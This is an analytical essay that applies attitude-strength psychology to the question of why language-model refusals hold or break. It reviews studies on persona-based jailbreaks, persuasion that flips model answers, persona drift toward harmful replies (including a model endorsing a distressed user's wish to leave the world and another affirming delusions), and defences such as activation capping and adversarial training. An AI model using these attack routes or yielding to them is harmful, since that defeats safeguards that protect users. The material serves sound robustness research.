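Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker ran those experiments to test what they called the amplification hypothesis, in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008). The hypothesis is that certainty strengthens an opinion's existing tendency to resist attack or give way, whereas most researchers had assumed that certainty hardens any opinion. An opinion tends to resist attack if the person's reactions all point the same way, and to give way if the person is ambivalent, with both favourable and unfavourable reactions. Certainty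 should therefore make the first kind of opinion more resistant and the second kind less so.

*An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009) reports an experiment in which people read either consistent or mixed reviews of a new department store, from a source with high or low credibility. The credible source made them more certain of their opinion. They then read another message intended to change their minds. The more certain people changed their opinion less if they had read consistent reviews, but more if they had read mixed ones. An experiment with information about a person instead of a store gave the same pattern.

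Another explanation is possible, because readers probably take both the praise and the criticism in mixed reviews more seriously when the source is credible, which would leave them more torn as well as more certain. A third experiment avoided this problem by priming confidence or doubt in a separate task, but it measured how well people's opinions predicted their intention to shop at the store, not how well those opinions resisted a message.

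Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, looked for the same effect in a telephone survey that asked Florida voters about abortion twice in 1999, roughly four months apart. A quarter of the voters gave a different answer the second time. Those who were sure they were right changed less often, but only if they had few mixed feelings about the issue. Among voters with very mixed feelings, the surer ones changed slightly more often, though this could easily be due to chance. The survey measured stability over time, so it supports only part of the hypothesis, namely that certainty helps a one-sided opinion last.

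Post-training rewards both helping and refusing, which leaves models with something like ambivalence about many requests. A question about how a poison affects the body could come from a nurse or a murderer, and both kinds of training bear on the answer. Whether amplification applies to models depends on what a model's confidence is. If it does apply, more confidence would protect the refusal of a plainly dangerous request but could make the response to a borderline one easier to change.

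### Two measures of a model's confidence

Researchers can measure the probability that a model gives to an answer, or they can ask the model how confident it is.

The probability comes from logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token. For a question with two options, a and b, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, calculated confidence as

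confidence(a) = exp(xₐ/τ) / [exp(xₐ/τ) + exp(x_b/τ)]

where xₐ and x_b are the logits of the two options. The number τ is a temperature that the researchers choose to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. If the match is good, the model is right on about 80% of the questions that it answers with a confidence of 0.80.

A model generates a statement of its confidence, such as a rating from 0 to 5, by the same process it uses to write anything else.

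Neither measure is clearly what psychologists mean by certainty, because a probability describes the answer rather than a judgement about the answer. For example, if a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, that figure measures its disposition to refuse, not any further judgement that refusing is right. The figure is more like the extremity of an attitude than like certainty.

Stated confidence is at least about the model's own answer, as a measure of certainty should be. But the number a model writes may reflect how confident people usually sound on the subject in its training text, and may have little to do with how easily the model would change its answer. According to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, certainty in people has "no objective measure" because it consists of how a person sees their own opinion. Psychologists can therefore rely on what people report. With a model, researchers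 would first have to show that the reported number reflects a judgement of any kind.

The probability measure also brings back the problem of circularity. A model that gives an answer with a probability of 0.6 will often give a different one when asked again, so it is trivial that low confidence predicts change. The certainty view is interesting only if confidence before an attack predicts how much change the attack adds to what asking again would produce.

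A researcher could test this view on refusals by sending a model each harmful request many times in plain wording, recording how often it refuses, and checking whether the requests it refuses most reliably are also the hardest to jailbreak. Measuring the model's confidence that a request is harmful would not be enough, because the reasoning models Yong and Bach studied recognised harmful requests and answered most of them anyway. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments used factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

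### Changing an answer after advice

Kumaran and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. In a second turn, they told the model how another language model had answered and gave that adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The first model could then change its answer. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

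The researchers could record a model's confidence in its first answer and then present the advice without showing the model that answer. This would be impossible with people, who remember what they said, but the models in these experiments had no memory beyond the text of the conversation.

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 variations. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. These figures average over advice that contradicted the first answer, agreed with it, or gave no answer. When the first answer was visible, the model changed it only after contrary advice, which overturned 39.2% of answers. When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice overturned 85.0% and agreement almost none. The averages imply that the model also changed about one hidden answer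 in eight when the adviser gave no answer, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had learned nothing new. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. To check that the model was not just copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept their first answer more often when they could see it. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice, so the researchers could not continue the comparison.

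Gemma's initial confidence predicted well whether it would change its answer. When the first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, the model nearly always switched below a certain level of confidence and abruptly became much more resistant above it. Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, 0.92 when it was 60% and 0.96 when it was 70%.

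These results support the certainty view, because contrary advice made the model switch answers far more often than asking again did, and confidence measured beforehand predicted which answers the model would keep despite that advice. They do not show that confidence caused the resistance. Showing the model its first answer raised both confidence and resistance, but it also gave the model an earlier statement to be consistent with, which might have been enough to increase resistance by itself.

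### How far the advice should have moved the model

Changing an answer after hearing contrary advice is often sensible. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the model with an ideal observer, which uses Bayes' theorem to adjust its confidence by as much as the advice justifies.

Suppose a model chooses option B with a confidence of 0.80, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens with probability 0.30. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which happens with probability 0.70. The model's confidence in B should then be

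P(B is correct | adviser says A) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

After contrary advice, an ideal observer switches its answer only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, here 0.70. Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of 0.96, when the ideal observer would keep its first answer and its confidence would fall only to about 91%. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should make no difference. Yet Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of 0.77 after contrary advice from such an adviser.

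When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have across all levels of accuracy. Agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have. If the model in the example overreacted by a factor of 2.58, its confidence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.37 and it would switch answers.

The model also overreacted to contrary advice when its first answer was visible, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing that answer. The boost more than offset the overreaction, so the model was slightly too confident on average. Whether it kept its answer depended on which of these two errors was larger.

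If this carries over to refusals, a refusal still visible in the conversation should make the next one more likely. The same bias would also make a model stick to a visible early concession, even if its developers didn't intend it to concede.

### Persuasion and stated confidence

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, put models under more sustained pressure. They asked six models yes-or-no questions in three domains (general facts, medicine and detecting veiled hate speech), then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns. The arguments relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and some versions added tactics such as politeness or statistics. After each turn, Huang and colleagues asked the question again outside the main conversation and took the answer from the model's token probabilities, because a model can reject an argument in words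 and still shift its answer.

They defined robustness as the percentage of questions on which the model had not switched from a right answer to a wrong one by the fourth turn. With the basic arguments, robustness on general facts ranged from 84.0% for GPT-4o-mini to 4.3% for Llama 3.2-3B. Robustness was lower on medical questions, where GPT-4o-mini scored 42.9%. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen 2.5 averaged 49.3% across the three domains in its 7-billion-parameter version and 32.5% in its 72-billion-parameter version.

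Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment but asked the models to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with every answer. They expected, based on research on people, that this might help, but average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 percentage points on average. The smaller Qwen model's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9% with the basic arguments.

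The effect varied widely across models and topics. Llama 3.2-3B mostly became more robust. Mistral 7B gained 36 points on general facts with the basic arguments, but often became less robust on hate speech. This may partly be a floor effect, since the gains came largely where a model had started near zero and could hardly do worse.

When a model eventually gave way, its stated confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell from turn to turn. Answers that survived kept high scores throughout, and a lower initial score predicted an earlier change. Stated confidence therefore predicted resistance, even though asking for it usually reduced resistance. A developer might use falling scores as a warning sign, but collecting them could weaken the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

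Huang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Asking for a score may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or the extra task may interfere with whatever keeps the answer stable. The scores may also be only weakly related to the model's internal state. Repeating the experiment with a request for an irrelevant number alongside each answer would help test for interference.

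They describe the result as the opposite of what happens in people, but the comparison is inexact. Petrocelli and colleagues made people clearer about an opinion by having them express it repeatedly. Rating one's confidence is different and may invite doubt. The closest equivalent in models is probably keeping the first answer visible, which did increase resistance in Kumaran and colleagues' study.

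Huang and colleagues' choice of questions also makes the results harder to interpret. They kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% probability, then gave the same 1,236 questions to every model. This doesn't establish that Llama 3.2-3B was also confident in the answers. Some of the quick changes of answer may have come from models with low initial confidence, which the certainty view would predict. The robustness measure also counts questions that a model got wrong from the start as ones on which it wasn't misled, so a model with fewer right answers can look more robust.

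All six models date from 2024, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test frontier models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models now in use. The differences among the six are still informative, because asking for a confidence score helped some models and badly hurt others of the same generation. Training the models on conversations in which they had given way also produced very uneven results.

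## The view that ties to the whole character make a behaviour hold

People also keep opinions they are not especially sure of, because giving them up would mean changing other things about themselves. A lifelong union member who doubts a particular strike might still refuse to cross the picket line, because crossing it would go against their friends, their principles and their idea of who they are. On this view, a language model's refusal likewise holds better if it is part of a character the model enacts in all its conversations than if the model learned it as an isolated habit.

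### Commitment and embeddedness

Pomerantz, Chaiken and Tordesillas (1995), in *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes*, distinguished embeddedness from another kind of strength, commitment, meaning attachment to one's position. They measured how much an issue involved people's sense of self, how certain people were, how important they found the issue, how much they knew about it and how extreme their position was. In a factor analysis, these measures fell into two groups, one reflecting each kind of strength.

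Commitment and embeddedness were both associated with a stronger intention to act on an attitude, but with different ways of handling evidence. More committed people thought about and judged the evidence more selectively, and ended up with more extreme attitudes. People with more embedded attitudes thought less selectively and looked for more information, though their memory was more selective. An embedded attitude can apparently last without the person refusing to consider evidence. These are correlations, however, so something else about people with embedded attitudes might explain their openness.

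The research that Eaton and colleagues reviewed is a reason to treat embeddedness as more than one thing. On their account, knowledge gives people abilities and importance gives them motives, so the two can affect resistance differently. For models, this suggests testing ties to a character separately from ties to factual knowledge.

### How links protect an opinion and how they spread damage

Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes*, describe an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that influence one another. Someone who believes snakes are dangerous comes to fear them, and someone who believes snakes help keep nature in balance also tends to think they are useful. Because people prefer these reactions to be consistent, each one shifts those connected to it towards agreement. In this model, a strong attitude is a highly connected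 network.

A toy example shows why connections might help. Suppose a belief has links to three others that agree with it, each pulling with a strength of 1, and an attack pushes the other way with a strength of 2. The belief holds, because 3 is more than 2. But if the attacker first overturns one of the three neighbours, that neighbour pulls the other way, the net pull falls to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the same attack succeeds. The overturned belief then pulls the two remaining neighbours towards the attacker's side, through the same links that had protected it.

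*A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) tested the model on 18,795 responses to American election surveys from 1980 to 2012. More connected attitudes towards presidential candidates were more stable and had more influence on behaviour, though no one tried to change respondents' opinions during the surveys. Connectivity was also higher among people interested in politics, so interest could account for some of the stability.

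In experiments, when people consider a message in light of values that matter to them, the attitudes they form hold up better against a later attack. The traditional explanation is that the attitude becomes linked to the value. Blankenship and Wegener (2008), in *Opening the Mind to Close It*, proposed instead that important values make the issue seem more important, so people think harder about the message. In their data, the amount of thinking helped explain the later resistance. Bringing important values to mind before people read the message also made them think harder about it, even when they weren't asked to connect the two. Some of the resistance attributed to an attitude's ties to values may therefore come from the extra thinking.

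There is also direct evidence that change spreads. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, found that changing one set of social values made compatible values more important to people and incompatible values less important. HuffPost's *Creating Attitude Change by Influencing Values* describes 2012 work by Blankenship, Wegener and Renee Murray on whether a campaigner who wants to change minds about a policy should discuss the policy itself or the value behind it, such as equality. They found that undermining people's confidence in a value weakened their support for policies connected to it. An attacker who can't win the argument about a policy can therefore try to undermine the value behind it.

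DeMarree, Petty and Briñol (2007), in *Self and Attitude Strength Parallels*, argue that people's views of themselves vary in strength just as their other attitudes do. Self-views that people hold with certainty tend to last. In one study, people with mixed feelings about themselves showed larger changes in self-esteem after false feedback on their performance. Tying an opinion to a weak self-concept would presumably do little to protect the opinion.

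### The prediction for models

If ties to a whole character make a model's behaviour hold, a behaviour learned as part of a coherent character should withstand attack better than the same behaviour learned alone. A fair test would train two copies of a model on identical refusals. One copy would also train on examples of a character who would naturally refuse in this way, such as a careful and honest adviser, and the other on the same amount of unrelated conversation. If both copies abandoned their refusals equally often under attack, the ties to the character would have added no resistance.

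Some evidence already hints that character matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name, and *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tries to make models less harmful by training them on personality traits. The most detailed evidence comes from one project that trained characters into small models and another that looked for the default character inside larger ones.

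### Training a character in three steps

AI companies use character training, a form of post-training that shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values, but they publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version and applied it to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each model separately on 11 personas. Some are mostly stylistic, such as the sarcastic, poetic and over-apologetic assistants. Others involve values, including a loving assistant, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice.

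The researchers first write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant's constitution, for example, includes a statement that the assistant is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.

The next step is distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions in character, with the constitution in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The small model answers the same questions without these instructions. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the small model's weights to make the in-character answers more likely relative to its own original answers. The training examples leave out the system prompt, so the small model learns to behave this way without instructions.

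In the last step, introspection, the newly trained model writes its own training data. Maiya and colleagues had each model write 10,000 reflections on itself, in response to prompts asking for things like a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. Each model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. They then finetuned the model on this text. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama turned its name into an acronym beginning "Low-key Language Assistant" and listed eight guiding principles.

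Introspection is the part of the method most relevant to embeddedness. Distillation teaches the model how the character answers questions, while the reflections from introspection connect those answers to a description of the character's history, beliefs and aims.

Maiya and colleagues also checked how training changed the model's choice of traits. They offered it two traits from a list of about 150 (such as "pedantic" and "supportive") and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model judged from the reply which trait it had adopted. They used 25,000 of these choices to give each trait an Elo score, the rating used in chess. After training, the model chose opposing traits less often, even though the constitutions describe only the traits the researchers wanted. Training on the loving constitution also made the three models' trait rankings more alike, raising their average correlation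 from 0.44 to 0.87.

This resembles the pattern that Maio and colleagues found in people, where raising some values lowers the ones that conflict with them. But it may have a simpler cause. Examples of a gentle assistant also show an assistant that isn't arrogant, so training on them could have suppressed arrogance directly, without any link between the two traits inside the model.

### Telling the model to drop the role

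To test how deeply ingrained the characters were, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 ordinary prompts, each with one of eight added instructions to stop playing a role. They trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had produced a reply, and counted a character as having survived if the classifier could still identify it. They compared character training with two methods that create a persona without changing the weights: describing the character in a system prompt, and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes.

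Personas set only by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training did best on average, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

In another test, the original model, before any character training, answered the user's opening question. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The scores below are F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of replies assigned to a persona that came from it, and recall R is the share of that persona's replies that the classifier found. A perfect classifier scores 1.

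| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer that it can see in the conversation. That makes this result more impressive, because the visible answer came from the ordinary assistant and the model mostly returned to its trained character anyway.

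Introspection may help because of the extra training rather than the self-descriptions, since it added about 8 million tokens to the roughly 6 million used in distillation. Maiya and colleagues did not test whether 8 million more tokens of ordinary in-character answers would have worked as well. They suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective text to find out why it helps. Both versions of each model, with and without introspection, also learned a whole persona, so comparing them does not test whether a behaviour holds better when learned within a character than when learned alone.

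The pressure was mild as well. Several of the eight instructions ask the model to respond naturally, or in the way that feels most like itself. A model whose default manner is now sarcastic can follow such an instruction by being sarcastic. For a model that is sarcastic only because of its system prompt, the same words cancel the earlier instruction. The comparison shows that character training changed the default, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to test, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to an attack. Other instructions are polite requests for a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and staying sarcastic after a request for neutrality is arguably a fault.

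Another problem is that the classifier may have learned to spot verbal habits left by training rather than the traits themselves. Maiya and colleagues trained it on replies that the methods they were comparing gave to the same 500 prompts. They warn that using models as judges may make their tests of trait preferences and coherence circular, and the same concern applies to their robustness tests. Since the classifier was trained on examples from every method, this probably doesn't explain why one method beat another. But it does make a score of 0.95 harder to interpret, because a model could score well by keeping a favourite phrase even if it had lost the value.

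These tests tracked the model's manner and did not measure whether its refusals survive adversarial pressure. When Maiya and colleagues asked differently trained versions of Llama where to buy steroids, the caring, casual, protective, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined, but their training changed how they did so.

The malicious assistant went through the same three steps as the loving one, and its results are included in the scores above, which are averages over all 11 personas. Training Llama on this persona lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%, probably because the persona's constitution calls for plausible answers that mislead. A method that makes a character durable will do so whether or not the character is good, so a developer who got the character slightly wrong would find the error harder to remove.

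### Finding the assistant inside a model

Most users meet a model's default persona, the helpful assistant, so its stability matters more than that of a sarcastic variant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this persona in the activations of three larger open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so a difference between two kinds of behaviour may show up as a direction from one group of points to another.

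The researchers wrote 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. They instructed each model to play every role while answering 240 questions chosen to bring out character, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers kept the answers in which the model had taken on the role and averaged the activations. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

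A statistical technique called principal component analysis then showed which directions accounted for most of the variation among the roles. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay almost at the end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues defined their Assistant Axis more simply, as

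v = a − r

where a is the average activation of the default assistant and r is the average over the roles that the model fully played. The result pointed in much the same direction as the leading component.

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by pushing the models' activations along it as they wrote. Pushing away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After a push, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

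They also tried 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to be someone likely to go along with a harmful request. These succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the harmful questions alone got harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the assistant made the jailbreaks succeed much less often, usually because the model steered its answer towards something harmless. In some models, refusals increased only slightly.

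Part of the axis already exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and applied it to the base models, which had only been pretrained. The base models then completed sentences about their purpose more often as a therapist or consultant would, and less often as someone with a religious calling would. Post-training seems to have built the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the models had already learned from text.

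### What moves a model away from the assistant

A conversation can move a model along the axis without anyone attempting a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding or writing. They moved much further away when the user was working through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussing whether AI is conscious.

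Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model in its assistant character. Messages that moved it out of that character included emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, demands to describe what its experience is like, and accusations that it was only performing its training.

This movement, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift, seems more abrupt than the name implies. In their analysis, the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depends mostly on the latest message. A conversation can still move gradually over many turns, because each message responds to what came before.

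The position matters because it helps predict harmful answers. In another experiment, the researchers opened 2,750 conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model gave harmful answers afterwards, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. Distance did not explain all of the variation, since the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

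Some conversations went badly wrong. Llama ended one by endorsing a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality.

### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the models near the assistant with what they call activation capping. At selected layers, they replaced the activation h with

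h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the activation lies at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it lies at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings it back to 5. The method therefore leaves the model alone until it strays too far.

Capping worked best with τ near the assistant's average position and the formula applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings cut harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When Lu and colleagues replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Llama recognised the signs of distress and Qwen no longer encouraged the delusions.

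A 60% cut is relative, so with starting rates like those above, between a quarter and somewhat over a third of the jailbreaks would still succeed. The researchers also chose the settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and tests, so the effect on new ones could be smaller. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that a model's character affects whether it gives in, because capping changes the model's position on the axis without changing the user's words.

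Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models to a particular region of the space of personas but "only loosely tethers them to it". None of the open models they studied was at the frontier or reasoned before answering, so the tether may well be tighter in newer systems. Some of what makes up the assistant may also lie outside a single direction.

### A self-concept or a role

In people, ties to the self protect an opinion partly because nobody can replace the self in the middle of an argument. In a persona-based jailbreak, an attacker tries to do this to a model by asking it to play a character who never had the assistant's reasons for refusing, without rebutting those reasons. If the refusal belongs only to the assistant character, it disappears with the assistant, and the more closely it is tied to the assistant, the more completely it might disappear.

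*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports this worry. It compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B before and after finetuning on a character. Jailbreaks that matched the character almost never worked on the original models and worked much more often on the finetuned ones. The paper attributes this to the prompts activating a character that training had left in the network. A coherent character can evidently help attackers as well as hinder them, at least when the character lends itself to misbehaviour.

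People and models also seem to respond differently when someone questions who they are. *Are some attitudes more self-defining than others?*, by Zunick, Teeny and Fazio, measured how much people felt particular attitudes reflected who they were. Attitudes towards their hometown scored higher than attitudes towards a brand of coffee. People were more inclined to speak up for attitudes that defined them, and the scores also predicted how they responded to a chance to write about an attitude after a threat to their sense of self. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, telling a model that it was merely performing its training was one of the things that moved it away from the assistant persona. One might expect this from someone dropping a role, but it is hard to reconcile with the model having a self-concept that it defends when challenged.

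Models tend to return to their default persona after leaving it, which they would not do if the role could be swapped entirely at will. In one conversation, a jailbreak led Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations of how to research investments, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's usual range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated trials. Maiya and colleagues' characters also returned after a turn in another voice.

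With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is closer to the behaviour of a human actor, who can play a thief while keeping their own values. For a model's refusals to be embedded in that sense, they would have to hold in every character it plays, which requires more than making the assistant's own character coherent. A direct test would ask models with and without character training to play new roles and see which still refuse unethical requests.

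## The view that earlier exposure to attack makes a behaviour hold

Someone can be sure of an opinion without ever having heard a good argument against it. In the early 1960s, William McGuire suspected that such opinions are fragile and that a mild attack beforehand would protect them. For language models, this view predicts that a model will refuse more reliably under attack if its training included hostile prompts paired with the right responses.

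### Beliefs that nobody attacks

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments rather than by collecting reasons in favour. This leaves them confident but unprepared for attack, as someone raised in a germ-free room is unprepared for a cold.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis used cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone questions them, in the first inoculation experiment because truisms should show the problem most clearly. According to Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, truisms also had a practical advantage. Students rated their agreement at more than 13 on a 15-point scale, which left plenty of room for an attack to lower their scores.

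For each truism, McGuire and Papageorgis gave students one of two kinds of defence or none. A supportive defence offered arguments for the truism. A refutational defence mentioned some arguments against it and then refuted them. A few days later, the students read a strong attack. Their belief fell less after a refutational defence than after a supportive one or none. On average, it made little difference whether students wrote their own defence or read one. The original report left out so much statistical detail that the size of the effect is hard to judge.

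McGuire's companion experiment, published the same year, quantifies the pattern. He had 168 students at the University of Illinois read messages about four truisms, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. To hide the purpose, he presented the session as a test of analytic thinking and asked them to underline the key clause in each paragraph. The supportive message on check-ups gave arguments for them, such as that they catch illness early. The refutational message presented and answered the objection that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities. The attack then developed such objections at full strength, with authoritative-sounding facts.

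| What students read | Mean belief (1 to 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence, then attack using the refuted objections | 12.16 |

The supportive defence seemed to work well until the attack came. Among students who read a defence and no attack, belief averaged 13.48 after the supportive message and 11.30 after the refutational one. The strength of a belief after a defence was therefore a poor guide to how well it would survive an attack. Similarly, a developer who checks only how reliably a model refuses plain requests could misjudge how well it will hold up under adversarial ones.

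Fransen and colleagues repeated the McGuire–Papageorgis experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities, using one truism about antibiotics and one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence.

| Defence | Belief before attack | Belief after attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supportive | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
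| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Fransen and colleagues call this a largely successful replication, and the difference in how far belief fell is well beyond chance. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the vaccine analogy suggests. Nearly half of the refutational defence's advantage over the supportive one comes from the refutational group's lower starting point, and after the attack the two groups were only 0.54 points apart. The researchers also dropped 188 students whose belief in either truism was below 10 after the defence. If the refutational essays had unsettled some of those students, dropping them would have left a group with firmer beliefs to face the attack. On antibiotics alone, the refutational defence was not clearly better than no defence (a fall of 1.06 against 1.40).

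### Threat and refutation

Inoculation theory attributes the protection to two ingredients, threat and refutation. Threat is a person's realisation that their belief is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. It can come from an explicit warning or just from an unexpected objection. Refutation gives the person answers they can use later.

Experiments on warnings test threat by itself, because a warning contains no counterarguments. William Benoit's 1998 synthesis of 12 such studies, cited by Wood and Quinn (2003) in *Forewarned and forearmed*, found that people warned before a message were less persuaded by it. The average correlation was 0.18, so the warning accounted for only about 3% of the variation in people's attitudes afterwards (0.18² ≈ 0.03). Benoit found the effect uniform across the conditions he examined, though other reviewers thought the effects of warnings varied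 widely.

The case for refutation comes from McGuire's companion experiment. Belief stayed close to its original level when the attack used objections that the defence had refuted, but the refutational defence alone gave no protection against new objections. A general sense of threat should have helped against both, so most of the benefit in that experiment must have come from the specific answers. Adding a supportive message to the refutational one gave no extra protection against the refuted objections.

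Neither experiment had a group that read the weakened objections without the answers, so neither could separate the effect of refutation from the effect of exposure. That comparison is awkward to make in people, because showing someone a good objection and leaving it unanswered is persuasion. A developer can separate the two when training a model, by showing it a hostile prompt and supplying the intended response without answering the prompt's arguments.

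### The prediction for models

A refusal learned only from plainly worded requests is the closest thing a model has to a truism, because the model refuses almost every time but its training never tested the refusal against attack. Inoculation theory predicts that such a refusal will be brittle. Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this: their models almost always refused plain harmful questions but complied with most of the persona-based jailbreaks.

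The theory also predicts that training on refusals that rebut an attacker's argument should work best. To test this, a developer could train four copies of a model on the same number of examples. The first copy would train on plain requests with unexplained refusals, the second on plain requests with refusals that give reasons, the third on hostile prompts with refusals that ignore the attacker's argument, and the fourth on the same hostile prompts with refusals that rebut it. If the third copy resisted attack as well as the fourth, exposure would be enough without refutation. If the second did as well as the fourth, the elaboration view would explain the result without inoculation.

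McGuire doubted that his findings would extend to controversial beliefs. Someone who already knows that others dispute their view has a motive to take in supporting arguments, so a supportive defence might work better for them. Pretraining text is full of disputes about what people should and shouldn't help with, so a refusal may not be a truism in every respect.

### Adversarial training

Machine learning has its own version of prior exposure, adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs chosen to make it fail. In a formula, the developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

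min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ; a(x), y) ]

Here x is a request, y is the intended response, and a is an attack from a set A, which turns the request into a hostile prompt a(x). The loss L is high when the model gives the intended response a low probability. The inner maximum finds the attack that produces the highest loss on the current model. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged (E) over the training examples.

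Suppose A contains two attacks and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model refuses. A role-play prompt leaves p at 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, while a translated prompt cuts p to 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. The inner step selects the translated prompt because its loss is higher, and the outer step changes the weights to make the model more likely to refuse it. Once the model refuses the translated prompt more reliably than the role-play prompt, the inner step selects the role-play prompt instead.

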